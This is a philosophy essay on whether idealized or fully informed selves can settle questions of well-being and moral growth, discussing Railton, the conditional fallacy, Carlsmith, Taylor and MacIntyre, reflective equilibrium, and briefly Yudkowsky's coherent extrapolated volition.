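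The theory can allow this, because Railton's adviser determines only what is good for the person advised. Railton accepts that some people may need unappealing things to flourish. He explains moral rightness separately, roughly as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. So Tomas-Plus might recommend the circle because Tomas was lonely, and Tomas's change could still be morally bad. To show that it was bad, Railton would rely on counting everyone's interests equally, which Tomas now rejects.

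### The conditional fallacy

On a simpler theory than Railton's, something is good for you if and only if you would want it for yourself once you were fully informed. The younger Mira knew little about how strangers lived, so learning about them from books was presumably good for her. But a fully informed Mira would already know everything in the books and would not want to learn it. The theory therefore implies that learning about strangers was not good for the younger Mira.

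Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A philosopher commits it by defining something in terms of what would happen under a certain condition, without noticing that the condition would change the thing being defined. Mira needed to learn because she was ignorant, and being fully informed would remove her ignorance. Shope (1978) argues in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* that the fallacy occurs in several theories of knowledge, in John Rawls's definition of "good", and in some versions of the ideal observer theory.

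This is a serious problem for a test of moral growth, because what people need to grow often depends on their faults. A man with a violent temper may need to leave the room when an argument starts. If becoming ideal would cure his temper, his ideal self would have no reason to leave.

The simple theory can also recommend things that do a person no good. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

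Railton avoids the mistake by asking what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want. In a footnote, he notes that the informed self, or adviser, has nothing left to learn and so wants no more knowledge for himself, but may still want his less informed self to seek it. Mira-Plus can therefore tell the younger Mira to read. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes the theory as designed to avoid this mistake. The philosopher David Sobel uses an adviser in a theory of reasons for action, and *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes him as saying that he does so to keep the reasons people have because they are not ideal.

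Railton also admits in his footnote that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being in the other person's place. He compares this with asking people about their preferences, which can change the preferences they report. He says we need a "perturbation theory" to deal with such effects. But to correct for them, we would have to know which of Mira-Plus's new desires were disturbances and which were insights, and people already disagree about this in the actual Mira's case.

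Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should use. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that is evidence of John's goals, not of what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, he might have a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer. We could require him to be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to define.

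Shemmer therefore considers requiring that the adviser be able to justify his advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose a man's fully informed self converts to a religion that the facts permit but do not require, and wants the man to convert too. The man would be unreasonable to convert just because his informed self did. Shemmer thinks the theory is coherent only if it excludes such advice, but argues that the theory then no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being. The requirement would also be hard to apply to Mira and Tomas, because the younger Mira trusted the elders of her community and Tomas trusts the circle.

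### Comparing whole lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, observes that people often think they could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. To advise Mira on what sort of person to become, Mira-Plus would need to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all argued that one mind may be unable to know all of this. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his example of first kisses. An adviser might want to know what every possible first kiss is like, but after trying a few, she could no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

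*Against utilitarianism*, an online analysis by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument. If the adviser lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly, but she will have forgotten Mira's life by the time she reaches Tomas's.

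She could write down her verdicts during each life. Suppose that while living as Mira she gives Mira's life 9 and Tomas's life 4, and that while living as Tomas she reverses the scores. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the verdicts. Pettigrew had to choose weights for a person's actual selves, and imaginary selves need weights too. A defender could say that a fully informed person would give the same verdict during every life, but would need to argue for that.

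Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains why choosing a life differs from choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change your tastes, but a person deciding whether to live attentively and sympathetically or with "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which of their sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

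How the adviser learns the facts may matter too. Railton suggests that we can often predict how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, so we might predict the adviser's desires by adding up many small changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'". If Mira-Plus learned about famines before she learned how lonely the old people in her community were, she might end up with different sympathies than if she had learned these things in the reverse order. Velleman adds, in criticizing Brandt, that the same facts can move us differently depending on how they are presented, for instance as a photograph instead of a table of figures.

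According to Gwern, Loeb worries that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that the verdicts might keep changing as more information came in. We could limit the adviser to the science of the person's own day, but then what is good for someone would implausibly depend on what scientists knew at the time.

Defenders have several replies, most of which Gwern surveys. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is roughly right, since people can choose ice cream without perfect precision. Another reply is to require less information. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Murphy (1999), who defends a theory based on actual desires,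 also says a more modest requirement might avoid the objection.

These replies are fairly persuasive as a defence of rough comparisons. A day with a good book is clearly better than a day of being attacked by baboons, to use an example from a reader of Gwern's analysis. It also helps that a test of moral growth usually needs to compare only two lives. But Mira's life and Tomas's differ in just the way Rosati describes, because each has developed a sensibility that the other has let fade or never had. Another reader suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better for that person. This may well be right in some cases, but then we could not use full information to determine whether Tomas has grown.

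### Why listen to the ideal self?

Even if an ideal adviser could exist, the person she advises might not care about her advice. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that tying people's good to their own motivations is appealing partly because it explains why they should take an interest in it. Rosati argues that full-information theories can break this connection. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must feel empathy, which the woman may lack. The adviser wants her to be more tactful, but the woman may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order.

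Sobel also raised the possibility that the ideal self would find the actual self so pathetic that it would wish the actual self dead. Murphy quotes Sobel's more general point that the limits idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, people may treasure an evening with an old friend partly because they have few such evenings left, and an adviser who had lived every possible life might find it hard to share that feeling.

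Gwern dismisses the worry about contempt as anthropomorphism, because a sufficiently powerful judge need not react as a tired or arrogant human would. That may be true, but the less the judge resembles a person, the harder it is to explain why its preferences should count as Mira's.

Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* gives a different reply to Rosati, who thinks that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that people's ideals are among their motives. If the younger Mira admired knowledgeable and imaginative people, she already had a reason to care what such a person would want for her. On this reply, Mira-Plus's authority comes partly from the younger Mira's wish to be better informed.

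Shemmer reports that Rosati herself similarly concedes that the ideal self need not be the same person as the actual self in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. Tubert also defends the adviser in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, arguing that this kind of theory depends too closely on the actual person's psychology to give anyone reasons unconnected to their own motivation.

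This works well for people who have the right ideals. But the younger Mira might have admired only loyalty and distrusted anyone who had read too much, and Tomas might think that a devoted friend should ignore advisers who have tried a thousand other friendships. Advice from their fully informed selves would then have no more authority for them than a stranger's. Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed would change people's motives for the better. But to show this, he needs a standard of improvement other than the informed self's approval, because that approval is what Rosati doubts.

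Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a related problem with the example of David, a miserable traveller who does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If the adviser recommends the festival because David already loves music, David's good depends on his present desires, which Railton wanted to avoid. If David would love music only once he was fully informed, it is unclear why this should matter to him now, when he may feel nothing for it. And if only the ideal David could know whether music is good for him, Zhuang thinks the theory may be circular, because it would define David's good by what the ideal David thinks is good.

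Railton could answer that David's ability to love music is a fact about him even if he has never heard any. This seems right about music, which David can try that evening, but less convincing when the advice would require him to become a very different person, because almost anyone might come to love almost anything after enough changes.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) asks why someone who thinks our attitudes create value should consult idealized attitudes rather than the ones we have. He compares this with telling the time. We put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be right. If the position of the hands determined the time, the watch could not be wrong, and we would not have this reason to replace the battery. Likewise, it makes sense to correct ignorance and confusion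 before relying on our attitudes if value is independent of them, but if they create value, it is unclear what purpose the correction would serve.

A subjectivist could say that idealizing gives more plausible results. Enoch thinks a theory also needs a rationale apart from giving the answers we wanted. He suspects that subjectivists begin with actual desires, notice that people want bad things, and then adjust the theory until it stops recommending them. He accepts that someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. But most people who check their desires before relying on them seem to think they are trying to find out what is really good.

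Sobel replies that the adviser needs information to forecast accurately what each option would be like. In a fair test of someone's favourite ice cream, the tasters clean their palates between flavours and vary the order, so that leftover toothpaste does not spoil whichever flavour they try first. The organisers want each person to react to the ice cream itself, and they don't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would be miserable together, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks that a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object, and that a subjectivist can therefore give it special authority without believing in independent facts about value.

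Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The reply does seem to explain why subjectivists care about some information. It also shows how much information they need, since they can leave out facts that would not improve the forecast. But the reply concerns what is good for the person choosing, and even there Sobel uses the ice cream example only to show that we can have a good reason to improve a procedure without knowing the right answer.

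The reply is harder to apply to Mira. Her younger self knew that strangers suffered and might even have imagined their suffering accurately. If she was indifferent to that suffering as it really was, Sobel's rationale gives no reason to correct her indifference. The same is true of Tomas, who still knows how people elsewhere live and die. If either of them was picturing a vague crowd rather than particular people, a better picture might change what they want. But that change would show what they care about, and only someone who already accepts a subjectivist theory of morality would conclude that it also shows what they owe to strangers.

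The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his view, subjectivism itself requires us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. Tomas's case shows why the role might matter. A theorist could clarify Tomas's present point of view by removing contradictions from his values and working out what they imply in situations he has never considered. Or the theorist could give him a thousand new experiences and accept whatever he wanted afterwards, which may replace that point of view. If a subjectivist consults Tomas because these are his values, the first procedure is easier to justify, but it could also leave him comfortably indifferent to strangers.

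### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using an idealization of this kind to guide a very powerful artificial intelligence. The system would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed, rather than on people's present wishes. Yudkowsky called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

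The proposal closely resembles Brandt's and Railton's theories, so Gwern thinks criticisms of them may also apply to it. One reader of his analysis notes that the system would ask idealized people what ethical theory to use, while Brandt and Railton use idealized desires to define a person's good. The conditional fallacy can arise in either case. Extrapolated people would have finished learning and arguing, so they might not value either, even though actual people still need to do both. The system would have to ask them what they want for us, as Railton does, and then distinguish good advice from contempt.

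A computer might be able to compare lives without living them, which would avoid the problem of the forgetful adviser. But the designers would still have to decide what counts as knowing more, and in what order the simulated people should learn things. Yudkowsky, like Beaulieu, gives our ideals a role when he refers to "the people we wished we were". If Mira wishes she were more open to strangers and Tomas wishes he were more devoted to his friends, their extrapolated selves may differ more than the two do now. Where they disagreed, the system would have no shared wish to act on.

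## Who decides what counts as good reflection?

To find out what Mira and Tomas would value after ideal reflection, we would first have to agree on how they should reflect. Mira might propose reading widely and imagining the lives of distant people. Tomas might propose long evenings with people who know him well, because he thinks solitary reading makes people cold. Each proposal would probably support the values of the person who made it.

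Carlsmith argues that every form of idealizing subjectivism faces this problem, because its defenders have to say which idealized version of a person counts. He considers choosing the idealization procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have if idealized. He finds problems with all three.

### Three ways to choose a procedure

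We can't judge a procedure for reflection by whether it improves people's knowledge and leaves their values alone. That test would work for Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. They could make Clippy much cleverer, then confirm that its values hadn't changed by checking that the instruction was still there. People have no such instruction to check. They have a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles, and the theory defines their values as whatever the procedure makes of that tangle.

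The best candidate for a procedure that ignores people's attitudes is giving them full information, as in the theories of Brandt and Railton. This helps Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Giovanni, however, has conflicting opinions. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these three opinions, and more facts may not tell him which. Carlsmith argues more generally, in the spirit of David Hume, that if the facts we know now can't tell us what to want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't either.

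Defenders therefore add conditions such as empathy, vivid imagination, calm and freedom from bias. But they then have to explain why we should trust people more when they are calm than when they are angry. Removing bias raises the problem of Enoch's watch again, because on this theory there is no truth about a person's values for a biased person to miss until the procedure has produced it. Carlsmith credits Nick Beckstead with suggesting that we borrow whatever ways of reasoning work in subjects with right answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, for example, we would prefer simple theories in ethics too. Carlsmith doesn't see why we should, since we preferred simplicity in physics because it led to the truth.

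Even a peaceful place to think may favour some values over others. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines people reflecting for as long as they like while the world outside is paused. Nobody there is starving, and there is no harm to prevent. People often commit themselves to helping others because they could stop something terrible that is happening, so those who reflect without emergencies might come to care more about planning a utopia than about relieving misery.

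We could instead let people use whatever procedure they now favour, but many are as unsure about how to reflect as they are about what to value. It is also unclear why their views about procedure should overrule their other attitudes. If Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't, most of us would side with the wish. But both are her desires, and we need a reason to favour her wish about the desire over the desire itself.

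A bigger problem is that people could never be wrong about the procedure. If you learned that your favourite way of reflecting would make you give up something you cherish, you might reasonably conclude that it isn't so good after all. But if the procedure gets its authority from your present approval, you have no grounds for that conclusion until you stop approving. The younger Mira might have approved of listening to her elders and never reading outsiders, and on this view she could not have been mistaken.

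If we reply that she wouldn't have approved of it had she thought about it properly, we are appealing to her idealized attitudes, so we need to know how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this reply to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

### Approval and checking

We could try to avoid this circularity by requiring that people who have been through a procedure approve of it. If they regret it, something does seem to be wrong with the procedure, but Carlsmith thinks the requirement is far too easy to meet. If he brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, he could probably do it in a way that left you grateful, since you would now believe that he had shown you what matters. So Mira's recommendation of reading and Tomas's recommendation of the circle are little evidence that either is a good way to reflect.

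We could also have someone else check the results. Carlsmith considers the proposal that what is valuable relative to you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, as long as another ten copies would endorse each step of that thinking after considering it for a thousand years. He then wonders why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a third group to check the second, and it feels to him like a game of naming the largest number.

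Engineers could also keep checking a bridge forever, but they can stop when another check isn't worth doing, because the bridge's strength doesn't depend on how often they check it. On the theory Carlsmith is criticizing, the final verdict makes things valuable. If a hundred copies would have reached a different verdict from ten, stopping at ten could change what is valuable, so the theory needs a reason for stopping there.

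More thinking could also produce someone we no longer understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him very seriously that creating the puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake.

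Carlsmith knows he would agree if he became galaxy Joe. But he also knows he could become an egoist by reading the right novel, so knowing where a process would take him doesn't settle whether to trust it. We often defer to experts whose reasoning we can't follow, but we can usually check their record. A patient who doesn't understand her surgeon can ask how many of the surgeon's other patients recovered. Carlsmith has no such way to check galaxy Joe's record on what is worth creating, because he would have to judge each success by his own values or by galaxy Joe's.

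Carlsmith is more willing to trust a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is not much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind. The ghost sees other people's lives vividly even when he has forgotten about them, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. Another commenter would also trust a wiser self only within roughly human limits. He cites the writer R. Scott Bakker's idea that our rules of thumb work only while the things they apply to stay much the same, and redesigning our minds would change those things.

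This is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that galaxy Joe is corrupt. A four-year-old would find most of her parents' concerns incomprehensible, yet those concerns could still be better than hers. On the other hand, Carlsmith doubts that we should decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would say if it had a galaxy-sized brain. The idealized self's opinion seems relevant for the child but not for the dog, and it isn't obvious which case is closer to that of a human being and galaxy Joe.

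### Neurath's boat

Perhaps we don't need to settle on the right procedure before we start. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, made a similar point about science. His colleague Rudolf Carnap held that some simple reports of observations, called protocol sentences, need no checking. In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) answered with the example of Kalon, a scholar who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he sees nothing in the room except a table, and with his right that he sees nothing except a bird. Scientists can't accept both reports, so they may have to reject even a report of an observation.

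Neurath concluded that science can't start from a blank slate. He illustrated this with the image Blackburn later used, of sailors who can never take their ship apart in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but not all of them at once, because they need the rest to stay afloat.

In the same way, people can question any of their values, or any of their views about how to reflect, while relying on the rest. Mira didn't have to prove that reading is a good way to reflect before she opened a book. If reading had made her despise everyone she knew, her affection for them would have given her a reason to reconsider the reading. She can therefore correct mistakes without a neutral foundation, and she doesn't need to complete an endless series of checks before trusting anything. This approach is less help to someone who wants the final result of reflection to define what is valuable, because reflection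 may never reach a final result.

The image of the ship also doesn't show that the repairs make it better. Neurath also imagined a sorting machine that rings a bell when a new sentence contradicts those already in the machine. We then have to replace the sentence or rebuild the machine, and the bell doesn't show which. Suppose Tomas noticed that sending money abroad left him with too little to help a friend in the circle, and stopped sending it. Later he noticed that he felt guilty about the people he no longer helped, and decided that the guilt was irrational. Finally, he gave up the belief that strangers had a claim on him, since he never acted on it. Each change resolved a conflict and relied on values he still had, but he could have resolved the same conflicts by spending fewer evenings with the circle.

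Sailors find out about a bad repair when the ship leaks, but Tomas may feel perfectly comfortable after a bad change to his values. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that real shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in dock. Even if they are right about ships, people do revise their beliefs while relying on them. The objection is still a useful reminder that some changes are riskier than others, just as a bad repair is more dangerous below the waterline. If Tomas had stopped listening to criticism early on, he would have had much more trouble noticing later bad changes.

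### Arguments from transitions

The philosopher Charles Taylor has a more ambitious account of how we can judge a change of values without a neutral standard. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he says that his students usually respond to moral disputes by asking for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that prove one side right. There don't seem to be any in deep disputes, but Taylor thinks we can sometimes do without them by looking at what happens when someone moves from one outlook to the other.

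He took this idea from Alasdair MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, first published in 1977. MacIntyre begins with ordinary people who discover that they have badly misunderstood their lives, such as a man who thinks his employers and colleagues value him highly and is suddenly fired. Hamlet is in a similar position when he comes home to the Danish court. According to MacIntyre, such people need a new story that explains both how they could sensibly have believed what they did and how those beliefs misled them so badly.

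Taylor applies this to physics. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing keeps moving unless something keeps pushing it, so they could not explain why a cannonball flies on after leaving the cannon. Galileo and his successors held that motion continues unless something stops it. This explained both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it, because they had been looking in the air for a push that didn't exist. Nobody can give an equally good account of physicists learning something by moving from Galileo's view to Aristotle's.

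Taylor thinks the older, Aristotelian view has to explain the enormous practical success of modern science and can't. An Aristotelian could still say that science should help us find our proper place in the universe, and that controlling nature is a lower sort of knowledge. But on that view, people who tinker with nature should never have found exact laws that apply everywhere.

Sometimes we can recognise an improvement without comparing how well the two outlooks perform. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When he realises that people can, he becomes confident that he loves her, because he reached this view by clearing up a confusion. In another example, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. He eventually realises that he has been acting as if the eldest child were owed something extra, a principle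 he would never have accepted if anyone had stated it. Taylor says that Pete is confident he has grown morally, because he could not keep his old belief once he saw what it was.

These arguments are meant to show only that one outlook is better than another, so a third may be better than both. Taylor quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most we can claim for our view is that it is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far". MacIntyre adds that our ideas about what makes an account the best will change too. In *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, Lutz (2019) calls this position the rationality of traditions and finds it in all of MacIntyre's philosophical work since 1977.

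If our standards for judging stories also change, we may later reject the standards that made a change look like an improvement. In *Ethical Diachronicity, Metaethical (Non-)Factualism, and the later Wittgenstein*, Humphries (2025) finds a similar problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of our basic commitments to a riverbed, which guides the river but slowly shifts. If every framework for judging values is valid only for a time, that idea may itself be valid only for a time. Humphries thinks we can still learn from looking closely at personal histories and fiction.

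### Could Tomas tell as good a story?

Mira can explain why she held her old values. The people she grew up with fed her, taught her and needed her, so she assumed that duties come from living together. Then she noticed that when her cousin broke his leg, she minded because it hurt him, not because he was her cousin. A stranger's broken leg hurts them just as much. She thinks she had confused the people whose pain she happened to see with the people whose pain matters.

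Unfortunately, Tomas can do the same. He was lonely, and he had come to believe that decent people worry about the whole world. Sending money abroad relieved his guilt for a few days, which he took as a sign that he had done his duty. Then he met people who needed him in particular, and he realised that his donations had been mostly about himself. This account explains why he held his old view and how it misled him.

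Neither story is as convincing as Pete's, because Pete could no longer defend his old principle once he saw it clearly. If someone had told the younger Tomas that he gave out of guilt, he could have replied that he felt guilty because people were starving. The younger Mira could have said she minded her cousin's pain so much because he was her cousin. The reverse changes also make sense. A man who leaves the circle might describe this as remembering the rest of the world, and a woman who returns to her community as remembering who raised her.

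The two sides may not even be able to describe the change in the same words. *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post, mentions his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish and English communities. The Irish call one town Doire Colmcille and the English call it Londonderry, and using either name suggests a view about whose town it is. Mira's old community would call her change a betrayal, and people who describe it that way are unlikely to see it as growth.

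Taylor makes another point that does distinguish them a little. He observes that people who reject a moral demand often accept it in principle and then make an excuse. Tomas says that concern spread over billions of people requires nothing of anyone. We could ask whether he would pull a drowning stranger out of a pond. If he would, he already thinks a stranger's life can have a claim on him, and it is unclear why the billions of others should cancel that claim when he can still help one of them. He would need a better excuse or a different view. If he says he would walk past, he rejects the premise this argument relies on. Taylor accepts that reason cannot persuade someone who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects a basic moral premise, though he thinks such people are rarer than we suppose.

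A corrupted thinker could also have an experience that feels just like Pete's change. In Taylor's example, Pete later accepted a description of his feelings that his parents had given the social worker. Taylor says a friend or parent often helps in this way, by offering an interpretation that shows someone's feelings to be confused. But a sect leader can also tell a recruit that her doubts are really pride. If she believes him, she will feel she has cleared up a confusion and be as confident as Pete.

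We can check parts of such stories. Pete's siblings could say whether he used to demand more than they got. Tomas's old letters might show that he gave cheerfully for years and felt no guilt until the circle began talking about it, which would make his story false. But a corrupted thinker might get all these facts right.

Levy argues in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* that Taylor's evidence about transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. Levy adds that even if the arguments succeeded, they would not show that a person who kept rejecting the new outlook was irrational. That seems right about Mira and Tomas, since each can sincerely tell a story in which the other lost something. But it is too pessimistic about cases like Pete's, in which someone gives up a belief he could not defend.

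MacIntyre's later work could even help Tomas's friends. First Things' *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre* reports his view that people become rational only by taking part in a community with shared rational practices, which may require something like a conversion. Tomas's friends could say that their circle offers exactly this, and that outsiders can't judge it. But *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) points out that a tradition can fail by running into a crisis that only another tradition can resolve, and that joining the other tradition then makes things more intelligible. So we can ask Tomas's friends what a crisis would look like for them. If every possible event would confirm their view, they have given up the possibility of failure, which MacIntyre relies on to make conversion rational.

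### Choices that create values

Carlsmith draws a different lesson from the failure to find a privileged procedure. He thinks people who wait for an idealized self to tell them what to value are overlooking the need to choose for themselves. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she acquires it. What she should do is now whatever she would do, but what she would do is try to do what she should. She can't get any further until she makes a choice that isn't an attempt to match some other choice.

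Carlsmith concludes that some choices about what to value create values instead of discovering them. He borrows Chang's terms and calls this an active approach to ethics, in contrast to a passive one that tries to match an existing standard. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact, and he has to decide how to respond to it. This applies even if every reasonable procedure would lead to the same self.

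One worry is that such choices are arbitrary. One commenter thinks this doesn't matter, because the desires and instincts we have to start from were already arbitrary. He also objects to Carlsmith calling a value-creating choice "infallible" in a sense, because it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out theory, but he thinks that choosing a career differs from picking one of two identical bales of hay, even if neither choice has a right answer. When he imagines choosing between the puppies and galaxy Joe's world, he hopes that he isn't making a giant mistake, and that hope is hard to explain if his choice creates the value.

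Another commenter doubts that anyone can stand back from all possible advisers and choose freely among them. People's histories also determine which advisers appeal to them. Tomas may feel he is creating his own values when he chooses the circle's advice, but his two years in the circle have affected what appeals to him.

Carlsmith's view also makes it harder to say that anyone has gone wrong. He thinks that devoting his life to eating bricks or torturing cats would be a mistake for him, because no plausible idealized version of him would want to. But he also thinks he can reject what his idealized selves want, even if they all agree. If he did so and chose to torture cats, it is unclear what would make this a mistake. Chang's limit on which commitments can create reasons would avoid the problem. Carlsmith accepts that subjectivists will have to allow that some coherent people with horrible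 values are making no mistake by their own standards.

Another commenter objects that the whole discussion treats ethics as voluntary, when much of it consists of rules against harming others. Carlsmith agrees that theories centred on groups may explain obligations better. This matters for Tomas because a starving stranger can reasonably deny that he gets to decide whether her hunger gives him a reason to help.

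### When to defer

Even if no process of reflection has final authority, people still have to decide when to trust one. Some cases are easy. One commenter imagines trying to solve a hard philosophical problem while tired, cold and distracted. It would be better to leave the problem to a version of yourself who has slept, and that version might do better still to organise a conference. Another commenter suggests taking small steps, each of which the person at the previous step would approve. He thinks this works well for fixing obvious problems, such as the risk of a catastrophe that leaves no time to think. After that, hard questions remain about which ways of reflecting are best, and he thinks even the easy steps involve some value judgements. Carlsmith agrees that it would often be reasonable to defer to such a process.

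There is more disagreement about how much people should rely on reflection. Someone might argue that deferring to a long process of reflection is always rational. If different procedures would all lead to the same values, people who stick to their present convictions will miss out, and if they wouldn't, no outcome is better than any other, so people lose nothing by deferring. A commenter replies that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, because they might give up a cause worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of some procedure. He thinks reflection is important to people in proportion to how likely they think it is to change their minds. Confident people could choose a conservative procedure that fills in details without endangering what they are sure of. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but adds that people who are very unsure of their values might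 reasonably be conservative too.

The commenter's rule keeps people from being talked out of bad values as well as good ones. The younger Mira was certain that she owed strangers nothing, so under the rule she had little to gain from reading about them. Tomas is now equally certain, so under the rule he has less reason to reflect, even though his confidence is a reason to reflect more if the circle produced it by keeping critics away.

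## Do careful reasoners end up with the same values?

Tomas and Mira might eventually agree if they both kept reflecting, listened to each other's arguments, corrected factual mistakes and gave up opinions they couldn't defend. If people who started with very different values regularly came to share the same ones, their starting points would matter less, and we would have some reason to trust the values they reached. But the method of reasoning that moral philosophers use most often does not guarantee such agreement.

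### From Goodman to Rawls and Daniels

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman, who argued in the 1950s that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We keep a rule if it fits the inferences we accept, and an inference if it fits our rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. For example, a gambler may think tails is due after five heads, then notice that he treats coin tosses as independent everywhere else, and drop the inference.

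John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgements, general principles and background beliefs have been adjusted to one another until they fit together. Rawls starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The nobleman who was about to inherit his estates would therefore have to set aside his opinion of landowners.

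Suppose the younger Mira tried this. She thinks she must feed her hungry cousin and visit her sick neighbour, but may ignore a beggar from the next valley. The principle "help members of your own community" fits all three judgements. If she stopped there, after resolving one or two odd cases, she would be in narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she would have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and whatever she knows about psychology, history and economics. She might learn that her community absorbed a neighbouring village three generations ago, and have to explain why the people of that village count as members but the beggar doesn't.

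In wide reflective equilibrium, a person may revise anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed, and doubted that anyone could consider all the arguments. Michael DePaul allows the process to include a moral conversion that leaves little of a person's original outlook. Catherine Elgin is more cautious and thinks we need a reason to give up a judgement that seemed acceptable at the start.

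Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form, saw that background beliefs might add no further support. Tomas could defend caring only about his friends with the theory that people can't truly care about anyone they haven't met. If he believes the theory only because it supports his way of life, it gives him no further reason to live that way. Daniels therefore requires background theories to have some support that doesn't come from the judgements they are meant to back up. Tomas would need evidence about how people care for those they have never met, and that evidence might contradict his theory.

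### Three claims, six orders

Giovanni, whom we met earlier, holds three opinions:

1. You must save a drowning child even if it ruins an expensive suit.
2. You may buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between these cases.

He can consistently hold any two of these claims, but not all three, because each pair implies that the remaining claim is false. The first and third imply that he must give the money, the second and third imply that he may let the child drown, and the first and second imply that there is a relevant difference.

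If Giovanni had met the claims one at a time and accepted each one that fitted what he already believed, he would have accepted the first two he met and rejected the last. Any of the three claims could have come last, so he could have ended up with three different sets of beliefs. If he met the second claim last, he would think he had to give the money away. If he met the third last, he would go on buying suits and believe that distance or some other difference matters. If he met the first last, he would think he could walk past the pond. Whichever set he ended up with, he would find no contradictions in it.

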